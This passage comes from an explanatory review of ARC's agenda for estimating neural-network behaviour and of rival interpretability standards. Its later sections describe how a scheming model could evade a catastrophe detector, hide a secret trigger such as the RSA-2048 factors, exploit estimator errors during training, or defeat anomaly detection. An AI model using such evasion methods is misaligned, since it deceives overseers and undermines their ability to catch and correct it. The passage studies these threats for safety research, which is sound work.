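Most of these results concern untrained networks with random weights. ARC plans to find good estimators for random networks and then adapt the estimators after each step of training.

ARC's first attempt concerns MLPs with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. Ordinary cumulant propagation may fail here because training can make high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones the method tracks. ARC instead writes the network as a polynomial in its inputs. The explanation contains tables of the polynomial's coefficients, and the estimator calculates the cumulants it needs from an infinite sum over those tables. The tables fit within the length limit, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training.

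By late 2025, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. It was still looking for a faster method for layers that were large but not enormous. Even a complete solution would not cover networks with more layers or networks in which training changes every weight.

ARC doesn't yet have a general way to identify structure or express it as an explanation. Its current best guess is that an explanation should be a form of compression, because any regularity in the weights allows a shorter description of them. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

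Another gap is that the random-network results use inputs from a known normal distribution, but nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. Researchers have to measure, for example, how often people ask for homework help. ARC is willing to learn this from samples because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimized to mislead.

For example, suppose inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. Researchers could estimate the mean from observed inputs and calculate the network's average output mechanistically. This can be more accurate than running the network on the same inputs and averaging the results. ARC had spent very little time on such problems by 2026, and real text is far less orderly than a bell curve.

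### Whether unexpected behavior always has a reason

The matching sampling principle relies on the no-coincidence principle, the belief that any behavior that would be extremely unlikely by chance has a structural reason.

ARC has stated a formal version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, for random reversible circuits. These circuits map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits, and no two inputs give the same output. The conjecture concerns circuits in which no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, the strings have 30 bits and about a million of them end in ten zeros. Each of these has a chance of roughly 1 in 1,000 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about 1,000 such inputs, and is extremely unlikely to have none.

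The conjecture is that some fast checking algorithm accepts at least one reasonably short explanation for every circuit that has the property, and rejects every explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The algorithm doesn't have to prove that the property holds.

In *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed a version of the conjecture that uses random neural networks instead of random circuits. Coincidences in a network's outputs are meaningful only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They showed that this holds for very wide networks if each neuron's activation function is non-linear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU must be shifted downward to meet the second condition. Their result makes the conjecture easier to state for neural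 networks but does not prove it.

The evidence for the belief comes mostly from mathematics, where ARC's researchers examined many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a simple heuristic explanation. A former ARC researcher has described the Hadamard conjecture as a troubling exception. The conjecture is that, for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC had not found a simple reason for it when the researcher left in January 2025.

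The belief is also hard to refute, because if an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC can always attribute this to an incomplete explanation. Even if a reason always exists, the no-coincidence conjecture doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle makes the stronger claim that it can be found in a reasonable time.

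### Obstacles to finding the reasons

The same researcher left because he had become very skeptical of the program. He was most concerned about facts that a network learns from data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the network explains this further, so an explanation has to include it as a brute fact. But "the model behaves well when asked to" is also a regularity in the data. If an explanation could include that as a brute fact too, it wouldn't help us tell whether the model is only pretending.

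ARC planned to have an automatic search choose what to explain by optimizing a score for explanations within a limited computing budget. He didn't see how to design such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better, but the search would have to rediscover Newton's theory to find it. The search might use up its budget this way before it reached anything relevant to deception.

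The world outside the model creates other obstacles. If a model solves problems by running code or searching the web, its success depends partly on tools that its weights don't describe. People usually explain what competent agents do by their goals. For example, there is food in the shop because the staff want to stock the shelves. An explanation of an AI system may also need to refer to goals, but "the AI wants the test to go well" is equally true of an honest system and of one that tampers with the test.

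He put the chance of the full program succeeding at roughly 0%, while saying that his colleagues usually gave it 10% to 20%.

One ARC researcher answered his worry by saying that ordinary training already determines which facts a language model memorizes and which it derives from something more general. Nobody has to specify this, since reducing prediction error is enough. A suitable score for explanations would make the same distinctions. It would treat "Obama follows Barack" as basic because the model does, but not deception, which the model would arrive at by reasoning from other things.

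The critic still objected that training succeeds because memorizing the right facts improves predictions, whereas explaining a model's deception doesn't improve its performance. The score would have to reward that explanation while ignoring many other facts that are equally irrelevant to performance.

Another ARC researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the question of learned facts. He had expected the question to be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but he now thought ARC should address both to some extent in parallel. The later matching sampling principle gives explanations a definite score, but it doesn't settle which learned facts an explanation may take for granted. ARC's proposal to sample the world but not the model is a start, though it has been worked out only for simple cases.

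### Why ARC wants to watch training

Even if a network has a good explanation, it might be impossible to find by studying the weights. Most cryptographers believe in the possibility of indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that the finished code reveals essentially nothing useful beyond what the program does on each input. ARC concludes that if someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. This worst-case argument does not establish that today's models are unreadable, because ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble anything.

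ARC proposes building the explanation during training, using an algorithm that would add each new fact or rule of thumb as the model learned it. If the model later used one of those facts in a harmful plan, the estimator could use the same fact to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, illustrates why the training process is so informative. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a string of random bits determine all of its weights. Together they give a very short description of a large network, but using that description requires repeating the training. ARC suspects that a good explanation might be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

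The need to run the explaining algorithm from the start of training also limits which models the method could cover. Developers often build new models by further training an old one, and an algorithm first run at that stage would miss most of what the model had learned. The former ARC researcher thought ARC considered this a potentially fatal problem that might force a developer to train a new model from scratch.

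## Where the three standards disagree and what each costs

Every explanation leaves part of a network unexplained. Causal scrubbing replaces that part with a random draw, a compact proof uses the worst case for it, and a heuristic argument assumes the unexplained pieces are unrelated. The three standards can therefore give three different results for the same explanation of a network.

### Three treatments of the same leftover

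In an invented example, a network answers correctly whenever the right answer's lead over its rivals is above zero. The part a researcher has explained contributes a lead of 3 on half the inputs and 5 on the other half. Four unexplained parts each add 1 on half the inputs and subtract 1 on the rest. The researcher doesn't know that all four add 1 when the explained part contributes 3, and all four subtract 1 when it contributes 5. The real lead is therefore always 7 or 1, so the network is always right.

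Causal scrubbing takes the values of the four parts from another input. This combines a lead of 3 with a loss of 4 a quarter of the time, so accuracy falls to 0.75. A proof subtracts 4 every time, so it certifies only the inputs with a lead of 5, and its bound is 0.5. A heuristic argument treats the four parts as independent, which gives a 1/16 chance that they all subtract 1. That causes an error only when the lead is 3, which is the case for half the inputs, so the estimated accuracy is 31/32, or about 0.97.

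The results converge as the explanation improves:

| What the explanation includes | Causal scrubbing | Compact proof | Heuristic argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the explained part | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| The four parts always have the same sign | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| They subtract only when the lead is 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Causal scrubbing and heuristic arguments make different independence assumptions. Causal scrubbing makes the parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out independent of the current input, but preserves the dependence among those parts by computing them all from one random input. A heuristic argument assumes both kinds of dependence are absent until someone points them out.

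Suppose the signs are reversed, so that the four parts subtract 1 when the lead is 3. The network is then right only half the time, but the first row of the table stays the same. The proof's bound is exact, and the other two numbers are too high. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might overcome structureless errors by replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. In this example, that would raise the result from 0.5 to 0.97 with either set of signs, although 0.5 is correct when they are reversed.

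### Explanations that say nothing

A useful standard should penalize an explanation that only restates the behavior, such as "the whole network computes its output". Causal scrubbing doesn't, because it tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable, and this hypothesis permits no real swaps. It also lets researchers replace the network's graph with a lookup table or, if the network's loss is always zero, with the number zero. Redwood Research acknowledges that such rewrites are unenlightening, but says the method only checks whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it describes a mechanism.

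The compact proofs standard penalizes the same empty explanation only for the length of its proof, which has to use brute force. Ayonrinde and Jaburi examine a similar case, the full record of a network's calculation on an input, which is a formal proof that the network gives a particular output. The record also meets their four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation: it is about the model itself, refers to real parts of it, traces causes step by step, and makes testable predictions. They don't consider it a good explanation, mainly because it compresses nothing.

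In surprise accounting, a lookup table for ARC's eight-input circuit counts as 256 bits, one for each entry. This penalty depends on keeping information out of the estimator, because an explanation could switch on a table built into the estimator with a single bit.

Each standard needs a second measure to rule out trivial explanations. For causal scrubbing, it is how specific the hypothesis is; for compact proofs, the length of the proof; and for heuristic arguments judged by surprise accounting, the number of bits in the explanation.

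### Whether anyone can set the trade-off without judgment

Redwood has not defined specificity, but one of its ideas is to limit how much a hypothesis can reduce the randomness of the scrubbed inputs. In the three-bit example, the hypothesis that only the first bit matters fixes one bit of each replacement and leaves two random, while the hypothesis that the whole string matters fixes all three. A limit of one bit would allow the first hypothesis and exclude the second, but someone has to choose the limit.

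One compact proof is clearly better than another if it is both shorter and gives a tighter bound. When one proof is shorter but the other gives a tighter bound, as with the best sub-cubic proof and the cubic one, the choice depends on how much extra computation the tighter bound is worth.

Surprise accounting measures everything in bits, and ARC compares its total to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for statistical models that penalizes both poor fit and extra parameters. This doesn't fully avoid the problem, because an explanation's own bits count once while the leftover surprise adds up over all the inputs, so the trade-off depends on how many inputs there are. In ARC's circuit, the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes about 15.1 bits of surprise over 256 inputs. Over 128 of those inputs, it would remove only about 7.5 bits, so including it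 would increase the total.

The limits in the matching sampling principle depend on the size of the network and the compute needed to sample it, not on the explanation, so researchers have a definite target. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the change of goal led the team to the details that made its algorithm accurate. Researchers still have to choose the distribution of inputs, the measure of error and what counts as "mechanistic".

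The choice of second measure can also change which explanation scores best. A sparse autoencoder, like a crosscoder, describes activations with a learned list of features. Researchers usually judge its simplicity by the number of active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length in bits instead avoided unwanted splitting of features into narrower ones and gave a principled way to choose how many features the list should contain.

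### One dangerous input in a million

In another invented case, a network reads 20 bits, and all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible inputs are equally likely. The network acts safely on every input except one, the trigger.

As with the earlier one-in-a-million failure, ten thousand random tests have about a 1% chance of including the trigger. A tester would need about 727,000 tests for an even chance of finding it.

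Causal scrubbing, which compares average scores, doesn't expose the false hypothesis that the network is safe on every input. Under that hypothesis, a researcher may swap any input for any other. The swapped-in input is still the trigger once in 2²⁰ draws, so the average score stays exactly the same. An adversary who forbids some of the swaps can't expose the error either, because the replacements still follow the original distribution. Comparing scores input by input would expose it, but only if the trigger were among the inputs tested.

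A proof that the network is safe on at least 95% of inputs, about the level of the cubic proof's accuracy bound, leaves about 52,000 inputs that it can't show to be safe. If the proof certifies particular groups of inputs, as the cubic proof does, a researcher can run the network on the remaining 52,000 and find the trigger. This is practical only because the network has so few possible inputs. If each input were 100 bits long instead of 20, the remaining 5% would be about 6 × 10²⁸ inputs.

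A heuristic argument can give the exact rate if it includes the right structure. Suppose the network has 20 neurons, each of which checks a different bit and is active on half of the inputs, and the disaster happens when all 20 are active. Multiplying twenty probabilities of one half gives 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in a million. This works only if someone has pointed out that the disaster requires all 20 neurons. A cruder argument might approximate the number of active neurons with a bell curve. The estimated chance that it exceeds 19.5 is then about 1 in 93,000, which is 11 times too high.

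Overlooked structure can also make an estimate too low. In a similar network where ten of the neurons copied the other ten, the disaster would happen on one input in 1,024. The estimate would still be one in a million until someone pointed out the copies.

Surprise accounting gives little incentive to find the trigger. An explanation that gives every input a 2⁻²⁰ chance of disaster leaves about 21.4 bits of surprise across all inputs combined. Naming the trigger adds 20 bits to the explanation and removes all of that surprise, so the total falls by less than 1.5 bits.

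Matching random sampling's accuracy is also a weak standard for extremely rare events, because guessing that they never happen already gives a tiny squared error. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock. For the 20-bit network, guessing a probability of zero has a squared error of about 9 × 10⁻¹³, while 10,000 random tests have an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰. The guess does better than sampling until the number of tests reaches the number of inputs.

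An estimator can't pass ARC's test by always answering zero, because it also has to work for networks that fail often. But on a network like this one, an estimator can match sampling's squared error without detecting the danger. Counting the disaster as minus one million wouldn't help, because it would multiply both errors by the same factor. Relative error, which Wu and colleagues reported in their tests on rare events, is more informative because a guess of zero always has a relative error of 100%.

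### Whether causal scrubbing is a heuristic argument

Causal scrubbing fits the general form of a heuristic estimator, with the hypothesis as the argument and the scrubbed expectation as the estimate. If the hypothesis includes no relations, the procedure matches answers with labels at random. Each claim that something matters restores a relation, and later claims can overturn the estimate. If the hypothesis is that everything matters, the procedure becomes ordinary sampling.

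Despite this resemblance, causal scrubbing isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it runs the network on sample inputs and generalizes from the results. Its purpose is also different, since researchers compare its result with an average they already know from sampling, while ARC wants to estimate averages that sampling can't measure.

A variation on scrubbing could do that too. Suppose a researcher runs the 20-bit network on 10,000 inputs, none of which is the trigger, and records which of the 20 neurons are active each time. Scrubbing normally keeps some of these values together, but Redwood Research regards drawing them from separate inputs as a reasonable test of a more specific hypothesis. If the researcher draws each neuron's value from a separate input and averages over every combination, the result is the product of 20 measured frequencies, which would typically be within about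 5% of 2⁻²⁰ even though the researcher never saw a disaster. Hilton and Gabriel Wu's method of recombining parts of a model's activations uses a similar idea.

Like any heuristic argument, the variation depends on the neurons really being independent. Causal scrubbing is therefore best described as a heuristic estimator that uses samples. There is no agreed way to count the bits in its hypotheses.

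### What philosophy of science and neuroscience add

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework combines criteria for good explanations from four traditions in the philosophy of science. It compares compact proofs with circuits, sparse autoencoders and simple clustering, but doesn't rate causal scrubbing or heuristic arguments. Compact proofs do well because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly.

One of the criteria is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as a local maximum of

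log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If both terms are in bits, this is ARC's total surprise with the sign reversed. The philosophical criterion thus supports ARC's way of combining the two measures. But it considers only small changes, so it can't choose between two very different explanations that are each hard to vary.

Another criterion in the framework is unification, the ability to explain several things with the same parts. Induction heads, for example, contribute to many tasks. Causal scrubbing, compact proofs and heuristic arguments each score an explanation of one average at a time, so an explanation's score does not improve when its parts also explain something else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs poorly on unification. They acknowledge that researchers with different purposes may reasonably weight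 the criteria differently, and that the field has no agreed definition of simplicity.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a set of questions instead of a score. They want researchers to ask whether they are studying the right kind of object, whether the network uses the information they found, what each part does, how the parts work together, and what stays the same under other conditions. They add that every answer depends partly on the method of measurement.

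The 20-bit network shows why a part's causal relevance should be distinguished from its causal role. Turning off any one of the 20 neurons prevents the disaster, so all of them are relevant. But the result is the same for every neuron, so it doesn't reveal which bit each one checks. To learn that, a researcher would have to predict how each neuron responds to particular bits and then test those predictions.

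Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When the experimenters briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Together, the results showed that either side could maintain the activity and help restore the other. Causal scrubbing's simultaneous swaps are like silencing both sides, but researchers need to compare several tests to work out how the parts depend on each other.

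### What each standard costs

The table lists surprise accounting and matching sampling separately because they have different requirements.

| Standard | Computation | Human labor | Access needed | Largest system reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation | Writing and refining each hypothesis | Weights and sample inputs | GPT-2 small, with mediocre results |
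| Compact proofs | 2²¹ to 2²⁵ operations for the largest of four numbers | Designing a proof for each task | Weights and a formal description of the inputs | Whole model: small networks trained on one task. Single MLP layer: a 33-million-parameter language model |
| Surprise accounting | No general method | Finding and scoring each explanation | Weights and a reference class; probably training history | A circuit with eight inputs |
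| Matching sampling | At most a constant multiple of sampling's | Designing the estimator, then little for each network | Weights and a known input distribution; probably training history for trained networks | Random MLPs 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep |

The sizes in the last column are not directly comparable. GPT-2 small is a real language model, but Buck Shlegeris described Redwood Research's results from scrubbing the model's name-completion circuit as "mediocre". The random MLPs have millions of weights but are untrained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its methods must work on trained networks to be useful in practice.

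Human labor has been the main burden of causal scrubbing and compact proofs. Shlegeris called causal scrubbing "moderately annoying" to implement and thought this was one reason few people had built on it. Redwood had done some work on searching for hypotheses automatically and hoped to do much more. Compact proofs take a lot of work to design, but researchers can reuse them on similar networks. Gross and colleagues, for example, tested their approach on another 604 networks with different input lengths.

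The Alignment Research Center wants to avoid studying each network by hand. It seeks full, algorithmic understanding, and says most interpretability researchers seek partial, human understanding. So far, its approach has shifted the labor to designing estimators. Computation also remains a concern for deep networks, because the constant factors in the faster version of Wu and colleagues' algorithm grow with the square of the depth rather than linearly.

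Access to the training history could be the hardest requirement to meet, because a developer can give an outside evaluator a model's weights and sample inputs at any time, but can provide training records only if it kept them.

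## Which standard could support a claim that a model is aligned

An explanation that meets one of the three standards accounts for an average score. To conclude from it that a model is aligned, a developer needs five further premises:

1. Someone can write misbehavior as a function f that scores the model's outputs.
2. The distribution D covers the situations the model will meet in use.
3. Someone can find an adequate explanation of the trained model, not just of a toy or an untrained network.
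4. Whatever the explanation leaves out hides no failure.
5. Developers can afford the work.

The failure rate also has to be very low. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare harmful behavior will occur. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day on average. Angell and colleagues write that current safety evaluations concentrate on finding inputs that lead to harm and take little account of the small chance that a model will respond harmfully to an input it usually handles well.

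### Using another model to score catastrophes

Nobody has a formula for whether an action is catastrophic, but another AI model could judge it. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI assistant, M, that helps with engineering projects and must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. A catastrophe detector, C, outputs 1 for each suggestion that is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of C(M(x)) over project descriptions x is then the probability of a catastrophe. If C is also a neural network, M and C together form one larger network, and researchers can try to explain its average output.

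ARC's default plan is to build C from a weaker model that people already trust. This model would get more time than M to compensate for being weaker, so it could examine every part of a suggestion. It could also check M's answers to questions for inconsistencies, run its own experiments, and flag anything it could not interpret.

A detector this thorough would be too slow to run on everything M does after deployment. Blocking a suggestion could also be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative. The Alignment Research Center would therefore use the detector during training. One process would search for a distribution of inputs that maximizes the average of C(M(x)), while another would adjust M to minimize it.

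In ordinary adversarial training, testers have to find an actual input that makes the model misbehave before they can train it not to. ARC's version needs only a distribution of inputs on which misbehavior is possible, if someone can estimate very small probabilities.

The detector doesn't have to catch every catastrophe. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a harmless model to take by accident, whereas a model that is waiting for a real opportunity to cause harm will occasionally mistake a test for one. Suppose such a model makes this mistake on one input in a billion, and the detector recognizes one in a thousand of the resulting actions. The detector then flags one input in a trillion on average. Sampling would never find a rate this low, but a good estimator might still distinguish it from a harmless model's much lower rate.

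### How a more capable model could fool the detector

This argument fails if M can find catastrophic actions that the detector has no chance of recognizing, and can distinguish them from those the detector might recognize. M could then take only the unrecognizable ones, and its estimated rate would be as low as a harmless model's. For example, it might propose a design whose danger depends on science beyond the detector's capabilities.

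False alarms cause a different problem. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and some harmless actions might similarly confuse a catastrophe detector. If a harmless model triggers false alarms more often than a deceptive model slips up, the scores no longer distinguish the two models.

ARC acknowledges that it doesn't know how to build a detector with the right properties. It had not prioritized this because it thought it was more likely to fail at estimating the probability of a catastrophe than at defining a catastrophe whose probability is worth estimating.

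Even a perfect catastrophe detector would support only a narrow claim, since a model can work against its users in many ways that are not catastrophic. A full alignment claim requires a score for good behavior in general. *A Mike's-Eye View* lists such a score as one of the main parts of ARC's plan and describes it as a mathematically defined function, however slow to compute, that rates a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. It calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and expects that ARC won't be able to test its ideas about it for years.

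No concise set of rules captures what people value. The proposal is therefore to build an AI that helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future judgment. But an AI scored on that judgment could raise its score by influencing it. If the score depends on whether a user is satisfied a year later, the AI can do well by improving the user's life or by persuading the user that their life has improved. ARC would need a score that rewards only actual improvement.

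Causal scrubbing, compact proofs and heuristic arguments all take f as given, so none of them solves this problem.

### Behaving well for the usual reason

ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection as a remedy for detectors that a model can fool. The method checks whether an output looks good for the usual reason. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, presents it as a way to detect bad behavior without knowing exactly what that behavior looks like.

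ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show. In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Later, the model correctly predicts that a diamond will appear on camera, but this time because a robber will replace the real one with a convincing fake.

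The proposed method has three steps:

1. Researchers collect situations in which the diamond really does stay in the vault, and find an explanation of why the model predicts that it will appear on camera.
2. When the model makes the same prediction for a new input, they check how much of the prediction this explanation accounts for.
3. If the explanation doesn't account for it, they flag the input.

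An input is an anomaly in this sense if the model processes it in an unusual way, even if the scene itself is ordinary. A strange scene that the model processes normally is not an anomaly. In one of ARC's toy problems, a network detects squares in the middle of an image. It usually responds because the image contains a square, but sometimes four unrelated lines happen to form one. The task is to use the network's activations to tell these cases apart.

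ARC would combine the anomaly detector, A, with the catastrophe detector, C. A(x) is 1 if C judges the output safe for an unusual reason. Training would minimize the average of the larger of C(M(x)) and A(x), so the model, M, would have to produce outputs that C judges safe for the usual reason. C would still have to be good enough that M could fool it only by planning to, because an accidental error might not involve any unusual reasoning.

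The same method might catch a model that behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. The model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world while it is honest, but once it starts to lie, they also vary with its strategy, which is a different mechanism. Developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on the input where it started to lie, though in some situations even a temporary shutdown could be disastrous.

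ARC thought that either heuristic arguments or causal scrubbing might supply the explanations. Compact proofs seem less suitable, because their bounds hold even if the explanation is wrong. However, if a proof showed that a model is safe on every possible input, its reasons for behaving well would not matter for safety.

### Why anomaly detection is on hold

ARC refers readers to David Matolcsi for objections to its agenda. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, put the full program's chance of success at roughly 0%. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he argues that ARC has no clear way to distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless novelty.

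Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in training, and an AI system honestly defends the diamond with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays on camera because it stays in the vault, but the defense relies on physics that the explanation doesn't cover. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" would flag this honest defense, but a broad one might miss a betrayal, because a scheming model always does what is most useful for gaining power and could behave well in training and turn on its developers later for that same reason.

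ARC's researchers accepted that false alarms were likely and proposed separating them from tampering by deleting half of the AI system's actions and checking whether the cameras still agree. If the system was faking the pictures on two cameras, one may now show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. If it was honestly defending the diamond, the robber may now win, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi's counterexample is a robber who also tampers with the cameras. An honest system then has to defend every camera, and deleting half of its actions may leave one camera accurate and another faked, so the system appears to have tampered with them. ARC had no solution to this case.

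ARC also considered an easier problem, called safe distillation, in which people trust a slow model but not a fast one. The task is to detect anomalies, which are inputs on which the two models would disagree, without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that this is possible in general. In chess, for example, the slow model could be an exhaustive search through every continuation, and the fast model could be a neural network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

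*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors that use a model's internal features to flag test examples that differ substantially from the training examples. Detection was accurate on some tasks, but no detector worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think these methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

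In late 2022, about a third of ARC's research was on using explanations to detect anomalies. By mid-2026 that work was mostly on hold. ARC is working first on explaining why models perform well, since it needs an explanation before it can check whether that explanation still applies. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned this approach to anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the document's author can't say how the method would work. Some people outside ARC are still trying to make it precise. *MAD Agenda*, a personal research plan, proposes several conjectures and argues that proving or refuting them would be progress.

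### Inputs that testers cannot produce

An average over D reveals little about inputs that are extremely rare under D. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor when he proposed the example. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't show it the factors because they don't know them. If they used random numbers instead, the correct factors would be so unlikely that the estimated risk would be practically zero. Matolcsi expects that training a model to lower such a tiny estimate would have no useful effect.

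Ordinary inputs can also cause problems. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If we assume the properties are independent, we estimate the probability of all three occurring together as (2/10,000)³, or about 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue. If one prompt in 100,000 has all three properties, this estimate is about a million times too low, and a sample of 10,000 will probably include no such prompt. The correlation comes from what people write, so examining the model may not reveal it.

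ARC replies that an estimate only has to reflect the information the model itself has. If the model predicts that it will encounter a particular opportunity to cause harm, the estimate should include the same prediction. While he was at ARC, Matolcsi tried to work out what this requires but never succeeded. If it means extracting the model's prediction from its internals, he considers it the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which ARC had hoped these estimates would help solve.

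A mathematician who reviewed ARC's agenda in 2026 questioned its assumption that real-world data, unlike a trained model, is safe to sample. Models increasingly read text from other models because users paste it into prompts, searches retrieve it, and AI agents send it to each other. The reviewer acknowledged that developers might filter this text out but doubted that filters could keep up.

The standards depend on D to different degrees. Causal scrubbing takes all its replacement values from inputs in D, so it can't test a situation that D omits. A compact proof avoids this problem if it certifies every possible input, but if it certifies only 95% of them, an attacker can concentrate on the other 5%.

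Researchers can apply a heuristic estimator to many distributions, including broader ones than they would sample from. ARC suggests adding noise to training inputs, or describing how a red team, a group that looks for harmful inputs, generates its attempts. The estimator could then calculate the probability that the team's process would produce a harmful input, even if the team never finds one. Neither approach helps with an input like the factors of RSA-2048.

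### Explaining a model that has learned from data

Nobody has an explanation of a current language model that could support a claim that it is aligned. Christiano illustrates this with randomly generated math problems. Nobody can predict a leading model's success rate on these problems by analyzing how the model works, although anyone can measure it.

One obstacle described earlier is that an explanation might treat good behavior as just another fact learned from data. ARC had been prepared to accept some regularities without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, but since 2026 it has aimed to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For instance, an estimator should predict how much a model's chance of beating a particular opponent falls when the model loses its queen, more accurately than someone could by playing out a set of games.

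An explanation can leave only facts about the data unexplained, and ARC prefers these facts to be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to represent, but the claim that a particular model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC's preference for simple facts would therefore count against assuming that claim.

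This answer makes ARC's program easier to refute, because ARC can no longer blame a failure to explain a purely computational system on brute facts. It doesn't provide a way to find the explanations. Matolcsi proposes testing the program by giving a chatbot ten random dictionary words and estimating the probability that it will write a response of at least 100 words that ends in a specific death threat. He considers a reliable estimate impossible because this could happen in so many unlikely ways. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there. ARC usually responds that the estimates only need to be good enough to detect a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe.

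### What the unexplained part could hide

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails on at most one query in a billion. A compact proof handles the unexplained part of the model most safely because it assumes the worst about that part, but it would need to prove a lower bound on accuracy of 0.999999999. A bound of 0.95 allows up to 50 million failures in a billion queries. Errors compound as networks grow, so compact proofs are currently furthest from giving a useful guarantee for the models where one matters most.

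Causal scrubbing could give a nearly perfect score to a false claim that a model is always safe, as with the 20-bit network that has a single dangerous input.

Heuristic arguments can produce estimates this low, but the estimates may be wrong if the arguments overlook a correlation. For example, a model might wait for a secret signal and run ten checks to confirm that it is genuine. Suppose one input in a thousand contains a genuine signal, and each check succeeds on those inputs and no others. An estimator that treats the checks as independent gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰ that all ten succeed, but the true probability is one in a thousand.

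ARC gives a simpler example of the same kind of mistake. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time doesn't retain how the first answer was computed, so it treats the answers as independent coin flips and predicts that they will match half the time. ARC concluded that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

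ARC accepts that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, but hopes that an estimator can use all the information that went into making the model. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe whenever its input satisfies 100 logical conditions, each of which a random input meets with probability 7/8. Treating the conditions as independent gives a probability of about 1 in 630,000. If the conditions are chosen at random, this estimate is correct on average. If training favored conditions that many inputs satisfy, the estimate may be far too low, but an explanation built during training could record this preference and correct the estimate.

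Using the estimate in training creates another risk. Developers who adjust a model until its estimated failure rate is low may get a safe model or one that exploits the estimator's errors. An estimator used in training therefore has to be more reliable than one used only to inspect a finished model.

### Whether developers could afford it

ARC's proposed training method requires repeated estimates as the model and the input distribution change. Under the matching sampling principle, each estimate should take no more than a constant multiple of the compute needed for sampling. But each sample would require running both the model and the catastrophe detector. If the detector takes 1,000 times as long as the model, an estimate that uses as much compute as 10,000 samples would use as much as about 10 million ordinary runs of the model.

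ARC's plan also allows an explanation to use at most as much compute as training, but nobody has shown that ARC can stay within this limit for a trained language model. Causal scrubbing and compact proofs have no comparable limit, because the compute they need depends on how complex the explanation is and how much the proof can leave out.

Developers would have to repeat the work for each new model, even one that an aligned AI had designed. Christiano says that ARC's methods can't guarantee that an aligned AI's successors will be aligned. The methods would only give the AI better alignment techniques to use when it builds those successors.

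### Judging methods by practical tasks

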